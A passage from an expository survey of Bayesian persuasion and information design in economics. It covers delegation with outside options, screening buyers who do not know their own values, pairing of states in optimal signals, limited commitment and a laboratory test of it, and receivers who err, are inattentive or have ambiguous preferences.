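This comparison suggests that an agent who can walk away should get more discretion. Augias and Uhe prove a general result of this kind for agents with a menu of outside options. They show that better outside options lead the principal to permit a larger set of actions if the density of types is log-concave and the agent's favourite action differs from the principal's by a constant. Outside options raise the bottom of the band of convex functions, because the principal must leave each type at least what he could get elsewhere.

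The running example shows a similar effect. Suppose the agent can always choose action 3/4, as well as 0 and 1. A cap of 1/4 now keeps only 34 percent of agents at 1/4, because those with r above 1/2 prefer 3/4. Lowering the cap would gain the principal 0.344 per unit and lose her 0.375, so she should raise it. The best cap is 3/8, the same cutoff we found when a law required the sender to disclose whether the state was above 3/4.

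Curello and Sinander also use the equivalence to study how changes in the agent's bias or type distribution affect his discretion. They construct the persuasion problem so that these changes affect only the sender's payoff, not the prior, because no change in the prior has a reliable effect on disclosure.

### Random actions

If the best signal uses bi-pooling, the principal may want to offer a lottery over actions. Suppose half of the agents have r = 1/3 and half have r = 2/3, and the principal again wants a low average action. Without lotteries, the lowest average she can achieve is 1/3, for example by permitting only 0, 2/3 and 1.

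Now suppose she permits 0, 1 and a lottery that gives action 1/2 with probability 2/3 and each extreme with probability 1/6. An agent with r = 1/3 is indifferent between 0 and the lottery, so he chooses 0. An agent with r = 2/3 is indifferent between 1 and the lottery, so he chooses the lottery, whose average is 1/2. The overall average falls to 1/4. Both types would choose 1/2 if she permitted it for certain, but the lottery's risk keeps the low type at 0.

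In the equivalent persuasion problem, the best signal induces posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. Fixed actions correspond to signals that divide the states into revealed and pooled intervals, and no such signal induces this pair of means. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that when payoffs are linear, as they are here, the equivalence covers all signals and all lotteries.

### Selling to buyers who do not know their own values

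A seller who offers several versions of a product faces a *screening* problem. He wants keen buyers to pay more, but they can choose a version meant for others. In Mussa and Rosen's 1978 model, a buyer with value ω who buys quality q gets ωq minus the price. Each buyer knows his own ω, and the seller typically offers a continuous range of qualities.

In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) let the seller also control what buyers learn about ω. For example, an online platform may know better than a customer how well a product suits her, and may inform her through recommendations. All buyers face the same menu and prices. For a fixed menu, the seller's profit depends only on the buyer's posterior mean, so choosing the buyer's information is an ordinary persuasion problem. The new difficulty is that the seller chooses the menu and the information together.

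They prove that if values and qualities are bounded, the best menu has finitely many items, even if values form a continuum. This is because pooling reduces *information rents*, the surplus that buyers keep because the seller cannot see their values. To keep keen buyers from choosing cheaper versions, the seller can charge for each increment of quality only what the least keen buyer of that increment would pay.

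Suppose buyers with values between v and v + ε know their values and buy qualities that rise steadily by a total of δ. Every buyer with a higher value pays an average of v + ε/2 per unit for this increase in quality. Now suppose the seller pools the buyers in the interval, so that they know only that their values lie in it, and sells them all the middle quality. The seller can charge v + ε/2 per unit for the first half of the increase, because that is the pooled buyers' average value. The seller can charge v + ε per unit for the second half, because everyone who buys it now has a value of at least v + ε. Every buyer with a higher value therefore pays δε/4 more than before.

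Pooling also wastes some surplus, because the buyers with the highest values in the interval no longer get the best qualities in it. If values are evenly spread, the loss is δε/12 per buyer in the interval. As ε shrinks, the share of buyers in the interval shrinks too, but the number of buyers who pay more does not, so pooling a narrow enough interval is always profitable. A seller who can adjust his menu therefore never lets the people who buy learn their values exactly across a whole interval, whereas a sender with an S-shaped payoff often reveals an interval of states.

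This argument still allows infinitely many items crowded together at the top of the menu. Bergemann and colleagues rule that out by showing that the gaps between neighbouring qualities must grow as quality rises. They also show that dividing the values into intervals is enough, with one message for each item and at most one more for people who don't buy.

Pooling can be optimal even if there are only a few possible values. If the values are evenly spaced, some pooling is optimal whenever their entropy exceeds log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits), the entropy of nine equally likely values.

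### When one item is enough

Bergemann and colleagues show that offering a single item is optimal if the marginal cost of quality is convex and the distribution of values does not have too heavy a tail. Both conditions limit what the seller could gain by offering a better version to the keenest buyers. Convex marginal cost makes further improvements expensive, and few buyers would pay a lot for them if the tail is not too heavy.

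For example, let a buyer's value ω be uniform on [0,1] and let quality q cost q²/2 to produce. If buyers know their values, the best menu sells quality 2ω − 1 to everyone with a value above 1/2 and earns a profit of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the seller controls the information, he can reveal only whether ω is above 1/3 and offer quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9. Buyers above the cutoff have an average value of 2/3, so they are just willing to pay. The profit is 2/3 × (4/9 − 2/9) = 4/27, or about 0.148. Adding a second quality would lower the profit.

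Trade could create a surplus of at most 1/6 here. The seller's share of this maximum rises from half to eight-ninths, and buyers get no surplus on average. As in the car dealer's test drive, a customer who is told to buy is indifferent between buying and not buying.

The result assumes that the seller provides the information for free. Bergemann and colleagues note that the seller might earn more by selling it separately, but they exclude this because platforms usually bundle recommendations with the products they sell. The equivalence between menus of signals and public signals can fail when the sender can charge for information, so it may not apply to that problem.

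## Which results survive when the assumptions are relaxed?

Most of the solutions so far assume that the sender's payoff depends only on the posterior mean, that he keeps his commitment, that the receiver reads his message and acts on it without error, and that the sender knows the distribution of her outside option. We can drop these assumptions one at a time.

### When the mean is not enough

Suppose a broker earns a higher commission on worse products. The customer still decides by her posterior mean m, but the broker's payoff u(m, ω) now also depends on the state ω, which here is the product's quality. Two messages that lead to the same posterior mean can therefore give him different expected payoffs.

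In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues solve a general version of this problem. The receiver chooses an action a between 0 and 1, and b(a, ω) is the rate at which her utility rises with a in state ω. They assume that

- both parties' utilities are smooth,
- for every belief, her expected utility has a single peak in a,
- her best action runs from 0 in the lowest state to 1 in the highest, and
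- the sender always prefers higher actions, while b rises with ω.

If b(a, ω) = ω − a, the receiver chooses her posterior mean.

Under these assumptions, the sender never needs to pool more than two states in one message. An action is best for the receiver exactly when b averages to zero under her belief, which is a linear condition on the belief. With three states, beliefs form a triangle, and the beliefs that lead to a given action form a straight line across it. At most two states are possible at each end of the line. The sender can therefore split any belief on the line into the two ends without changing the receiver's action or anyone's payoff.

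The single-peak assumption is essential. Suppose the sender has three castles, one of them undefended, and an attacker can attack two. She wins two-thirds of the time if the sender says nothing, but always wins if he reveals that the undefended castle is one of a particular two, because she can attack both.

When the sender's payoff depends only on the mean, he gains nothing by pairing states. In the running example, he could replace the pool above 1/4 by pairing each state ω with 5/4 − ω. Every pair has the same mean as the pool, 5/8, so his payoff stays the same. When the payoff also depends on the state, he can often gain by giving different pairs different means.

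### Why extreme states go together

A signal is *single-dipped* if, whenever one message pools two states and another message can occur in a state between them, the message for the outer pair leads to an action at least as high. Moving from the lower outer state to the higher one, the action dips and then recovers. Writing partial derivatives as subscripts, Kolotilin and colleagues prove that some single-dipped signal is optimal if both

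b_aω(a, ω) / b_ω(a, ω) and u_aω(a₂, ω) / b_ω(a₁, ω)

are increasing in ω, for every a and every a₁ ≤ a₂. If either ratio is strictly increasing, every optimal signal pools at most two states per message and gives outer pairs strictly higher actions.

When the receiver's action is her posterior mean, the condition reduces to convexity in ω of u_m(m, ω), the sender's gain from a slightly higher mean. Suppose that two outer states share a message with mean m₁, and that a state between them has a message with a higher mean m₂. The sender can move a little probability from the outer states to the m₂ message and the same amount from the middle state to the m₁ message, choosing the mix of outer states so that both means stay the same. This spreads out the states behind the m₂ message, and the sender gains if u(m₂, ω) − u(m₁, ω) is convex in ω.

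For example, let ω lie between 1/e and e (about 0.37 and 2.72) with density 1/(2ω), and let the broker's payoff be m/ω, as it is if outside options are uniform between 0 and e and his commission is e/ω. Then u_m = 1/ω is strictly convex in ω. Kolotilin and colleagues show that he should pool each state ω below 1 with the state 1/ω, in equal proportions. The worst and best products share a message, which has the highest mean, 1.54. He reveals only state 1, and the message that does so has the lowest mean.

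A price function confirms that this is optimal. For every m and ω,

m/ω + m(ω − m) ≤ (ω + 1/ω)²/4,

because the left side is a parabola in m that peaks at m = (ω + 1/ω)/2. Now average both sides under any signal. The term m(ω − m) averages to zero, since the states behind each message average m. No signal can therefore earn more than the average of the right side, which is about 1.407, and the pairs earn exactly that. Full disclosure earns 1 and no disclosure about 1.381.

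All the pairs in this example are nested inside one another. Kolotilin and colleagues call this *negative assortative disclosure*. It is optimal if the states fill an interval, the strict single-dipping condition holds, and for any two states there is some proportion in which the sender strictly prefers to pool them. In other problems the sender may reveal the states below a cutoff and pair those above it. This pattern is the closest to upper censorship, but the sender uses many messages above the cutoff instead of one.

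Pooling an interval can therefore stop being optimal when the assumptions change slightly. Kolotilin and colleagues show that with three or more states, disclosing nothing is optimal only for exceptional payoffs. But the sender may lose little by keeping the old signal. The broker gets 98 percent of his best payoff by saying nothing, and if a payoff function changes by at most ε everywhere, the signal that was optimal before still gives a payoff within 2ε of the new optimum. This matters because the new optimal signals may be impractical. In Goldstein and Leitner's model of stress tests, a regulator pools the weakest of the banks it wants to save with the strongest banks, and Kolotilin and colleagues doubt that anyone could design such a test.

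Pairing can also require randomisation when no single state has positive probability. In one example with states between −1 and 3, the only optimal signal sometimes reveals a negative state ω and sometimes pools it with −3ω.

### Two features of the state

Rayo and Segal's sender has prospects that differ in value to the receiver, ω₁, and in profit to himself, ω₂. If outside options are uniform on [0,1], she accepts with probability m₁, the posterior mean of ω₁, and acceptance then earns him m₂ on average. His payoff is

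m₁m₂ = [(m₁ + m₂)² − (m₁ − m₂)²] / 4.

The sender's payoff is convex in the mean of the sum ω₁ + ω₂ and concave in the mean of the difference, so the sender wants to reveal the sum and hide the difference. According to Dworczak and Kolotilin, these aims conflict, which is why the sender in Rayo and Segal's model pools profitable prospects with relevant ones.

There is no conflict if the prior treats the two features symmetrically. Announcing the sum then reveals nothing about which feature is larger, so m₁ and m₂ are equal. By Jensen's inequality, no signal does better. With independent features, each uniform on [0,1], the sender earns 7/24 ≈ 0.292, compared with 0.25 from full disclosure or no disclosure. The broker's pairing also reveals only the sum of two features. His payoff m/ω combines the features ω and 1/ω, and each pair consists of the only two states with the same sum ω + 1/ω.

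For general quadratic payoffs, Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, under regularity conditions, the best signal divides the plane of states into downward-sloping line segments and reveals only which segment contains the state. The sender thus reveals a weighted sum of the two features, with weights that may differ between segments. Price functions can still be used to prove optimality, but a single cutoff no longer separates revealed states from pooled ones.

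### A report that the sender may alter

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) let the sender's commitment fail with some probability. The sender announces a signal. With probability χ, called his *credibility*, the signal generates the message. Otherwise he sees the state and sends any message he likes. The receiver does not know which happened. Credibility is the same in every state, there are finitely many states and actions, and the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. With χ = 1 this is Bayesian persuasion, and with χ = 0 it is *cheap talk*, in which the sender can send any message without directly affecting payoffs.

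In the main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm's profits are as follows.

| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and 1 if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Without information, it invests 1. With full credibility, the leader's best report leads to beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability, so the average investment is 3/2.

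A leader who can alter the report will always send the most favourable message. The firm invests 2 after that message only if it still believes that the economy is good with probability at least 3/4, given that the message may be false. Suppose χ = 2/3 and the bank's own report is perfectly accurate. The firm then sees "good" whenever the economy is good (probability 1/2) and whenever it is bad and the leader interferes (probability 1/6). Its belief after "good" is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, which is just enough for it to invest 2. Average investment is therefore 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

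If χ is any lower, even a perfectly accurate bank can't make "good" convincing. The leader can then do no better than provide no information, so average investment drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1. The leader's best payoff is

- 3/2 if χ is at least 3/4,
- 2χ if χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, and
- 1 if χ is below 2/3.

The prosecutor's conviction rate drops even more sharply. If his investigation is honest with probability at least 4/7, he can still obtain convictions in 60 percent of cases by making the honest version more accurate to offset the tampering. If that probability is below 4/7, the judge never convicts.

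Concavification survives in a modified form when the sender can sometimes alter the official report. No message in the official report can give him a higher payoff than an altered report does, because otherwise he would send that message himself when altering the report. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cap his payoff function at the payoff from altered reports before they concavify it.

For some prior and some level of credibility χ, a small loss of credibility causes an abrupt drop in the sender's payoff, unless revealing the state would give him his best possible payoff whatever the state is. But a drop just below χ = 1 is rare. It cannot happen if each state has positive probability under some belief that gives the sender his best payoff, and almost all preferences satisfy this condition. The full-commitment solution is therefore usually a good guide when commitment is nearly complete.

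Weaker credibility can benefit the receiver. The firm's expected profit is 1/4 when χ = 1, the same as with no report. It rises to 1/3 when χ = 2/3, because the leader then has to commission a more accurate report.

Neither effect appears in the running example, where outside options vary smoothly. If χ falls from 1 to 1/2, the sender raises the cutoff in his official signal from 0.25 to about 0.36, and his payoff falls only from 0.526 to 0.515. The receiver's payoff falls too, from 0.127 to 0.110, because the extra disclosure doesn't make up for the altered messages.

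### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested a two-state version of this model on 384 New York University undergraduates. In each of 25 rounds, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if she guessed red. The sender first chose a public rule for sending messages. He then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule, but the revision took effect only with probability 1 − χ. Each subject faced a single value of χ, either 0.2, 0.8 or 1.

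The experiment also varied what senders could say. In half of the sessions, they could send any message. In the other half, information was *verifiable*, so a sender could only report the true colour or stay silent.

Theory predicts that commitment makes the sender reveal more with free messages and less with verifiable ones. With free messages, a sender who cannot commit tells the receiver nothing, like the prosecutor, and commitment lets him tell her something. With verifiable messages, a sender who cannot commit always proves that a red ball is red, so the receiver infers from his silence that the ball is blue. Commitment lets him stay silent about some red balls too, which makes his silence more persuasive.

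Fréchette and colleagues measured informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a receiver using Bayes' rule would make. The table gives averages over the last ten rounds.

| | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Free messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
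| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both effects were in the predicted direction, and senders revised their rules as predicted. With free messages and χ = 0.8, the correlation was 0.43 under the rules senders announced and 0.02 under their revised rules. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

The sizes of the effects are further from the theory's predictions. With full commitment the type of message should not matter, but the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders behaved as if they had no commitment. These senders revealed too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could. The correlation is calculated for a receiver who makes no mistakes, so receivers' actual mistakes do not affect it directly.

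The experimental results support the basic logic of commitment more than the exact solutions. They are consistent with the prediction that persuasion collapses at χ = 1/2 in this game, but no session used a value near 1/2. The experiment also had only two states, so it could not test whether people choose to censor an interval.

### A receiver who makes mistakes

Receivers in the experiment became more likely to guess red as the evidence for red grew, but they did not switch sharply at a belief of 1/2. A sender facing them would have done best by revealing more information than is optimal in theory.

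The logit rule from the discussion of upper censorship describes a receiver of this kind. If her outside option is r, she accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(m − r))),

where β measures her rationality. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she approaches a receiver who never errs. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study logit receivers with two actions, finitely many states and a sender who knows r. If acceptance is worth the same to him in every state, upper censorship is optimal for every β, though he may have to split the cutoff state.

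With a fully rational receiver, the sender could either pool or reveal the states below the cutoff, because the receiver rejects in all of them. A logit receiver sometimes accepts in these states, and her acceptance probability is convex there, so the sender does better to reveal them. With n states, a signal that only recommends acceptance or rejection may earn only a fraction of order 1/n of the best payoff.

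Feng and colleagues prove that a sender who doesn't know β can use the censorship signal designed for a rational receiver and still earn at least half of what he could get if he knew β. The best signal for a logit receiver has a smaller pool, in which she accepts with probability at most 1. The rational receiver's signal pools those states too, and she then accepts in them at least half of the time because the pool's mean is at least r. She also accepts at least half of the time in the states that only the rational receiver's signal pools, and revealing those states would lead her to accept at most half of the time.

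For example, the car dealer's test drive gives a posterior mean of exactly 3/4 to customers whose outside option is 3/4. If β = 20, a customer buys 88 percent of the time when her mean is 0.1 above her outside option, but only half the time when she is indifferent. The dealer then sells to 25 percent of customers. Raising the test drive's cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.62 would increase sales to nearly 30 percent.

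These results depend on the sender valuing acceptance equally in every state. If that value varies, even the best censorship signal may give the sender only a fraction of order 1/n of the optimum. If β is also unknown, no signal guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum, even with two states.

### A receiver who may not pay attention

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies a receiver who must make an effort to see the message. She knows the sender's signal and chooses the probability e of seeing the message it produces, at a cost of λk(e), where k is continuous. With probability 1 − e she sees nothing and acts on the prior. Both λ and her outside option r are private and independent of the state, and no single state has positive probability.

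Her gain from seeing the message is the height at r of the signal's integral curve minus that of the no-disclosure curve. This gain is largest when r equals the prior mean, where she is least sure what to do. Because her effort depends on the whole distribution H, the sender's payoff can no longer be written as the average of a function u(m), and the usual price functions do not apply directly.

Dall'Ara proves that upper censorship is optimal if the distribution of outside options has a single peak. A menu of signals still does no better than a single signal. The sender reveals more when attention has a small cost than when it is free.

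Suppose reading the message costs every receiver in the running example 0.02. With the usual cutoff of 1/4, only receivers with outside options between 0.2 and about 0.598 read it. Those with outside options slightly above 0.598 would accept after a good message, but they would gain too little to justify reading, so they reject without reading. If the sender raises the cutoff, the good message becomes more favorable and some of these receivers read it. The best cutoff is about 0.278, at which receivers with outside options up to 0.611 read the message. The sender's payoff is then about 0.512, down from 0.526.

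If the sender also values attention for its own sake, as a media outlet might, the best signal may include a second pool. That signal then has the same form as double censorship, although the sender chooses it freely.

The receiver in this model either sees the message in full or misses it. Other kinds of inattention can change which signal is optimal. Dall'Ara notes that upper censorship remains optimal in a model by Bloedel and Segal, where the attention cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, but that the optimal signal in a model by Wei has only two messages.

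### A sender who does not know the receiver's preferences

Finally, suppose a politician must decide how to disclose the benefits of a welfare programme, but knows only the average benefit that voters require before they support it. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023), the sender knows that outside options lie between 0 and 1 and have mean r*, but not their distribution G. He chooses the signal with the highest probability of acceptance under the worst possible G. An indifferent receiver rejects.

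No signal can guarantee more than 1 − r*, because a share r* of receivers may have an outside option of 1 and never accept, while the rest have an outside option of 0.

Upper censorship performs badly by this standard. In the running example, the average outside option is 1/2 and the usual signal has a pool mean of 5/8. If 80 percent of receivers had an outside option of exactly 5/8 and the rest had 0, the average would still be 1/2, but only 20 percent would accept. Under full disclosure, a receiver with outside option r accepts with probability 1 − r. This is linear in r, so the average probability of acceptance is 1/2 for every distribution of outside options with an average of 1/2. Full disclosure therefore reaches the upper bound and is optimal.

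For the same reason, the sender in the general solution spreads posterior means evenly over an interval, which leaves no single mean for outside options to cluster just above. Sapiro-Gheiler shows that the best distribution of posterior means is unique if the state is 1 with probability π ≤ 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

| Average outside option r* | Best distribution of posterior means |
|---|---|
| At most π | Uniform on [0, 2π] |
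| Between π and 1/2 | 0 with probability 1 − π/r*, otherwise uniform on [0, 2r*] |
| At least 1/2 | 0 with probability 1 − 2π, otherwise uniform on [0, 1] |

For example, with π = 1/3 and r* = 2/5, the sender reveals state 0 with probability 1/6 and otherwise makes the posterior uniform between 0 and 0.8. This guarantees that at least 5/12 of receivers accept. If π is above 1/2, every distribution H with mean π and H(x) ≤ x for all x is optimal. For any finite number of states, or a continuous prior with a single peak, one optimal distribution is again uniform on an interval, with extra probability at its lower end.

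In the running example, the sender gives up little by cautiously choosing full disclosure. If outside options have the distribution G(r) = 3r² − 2r³, he gets 0.5 instead of the 0.526 he would get from censorship. If he relies on this G and is wrong, censorship could leave him with 0.2.
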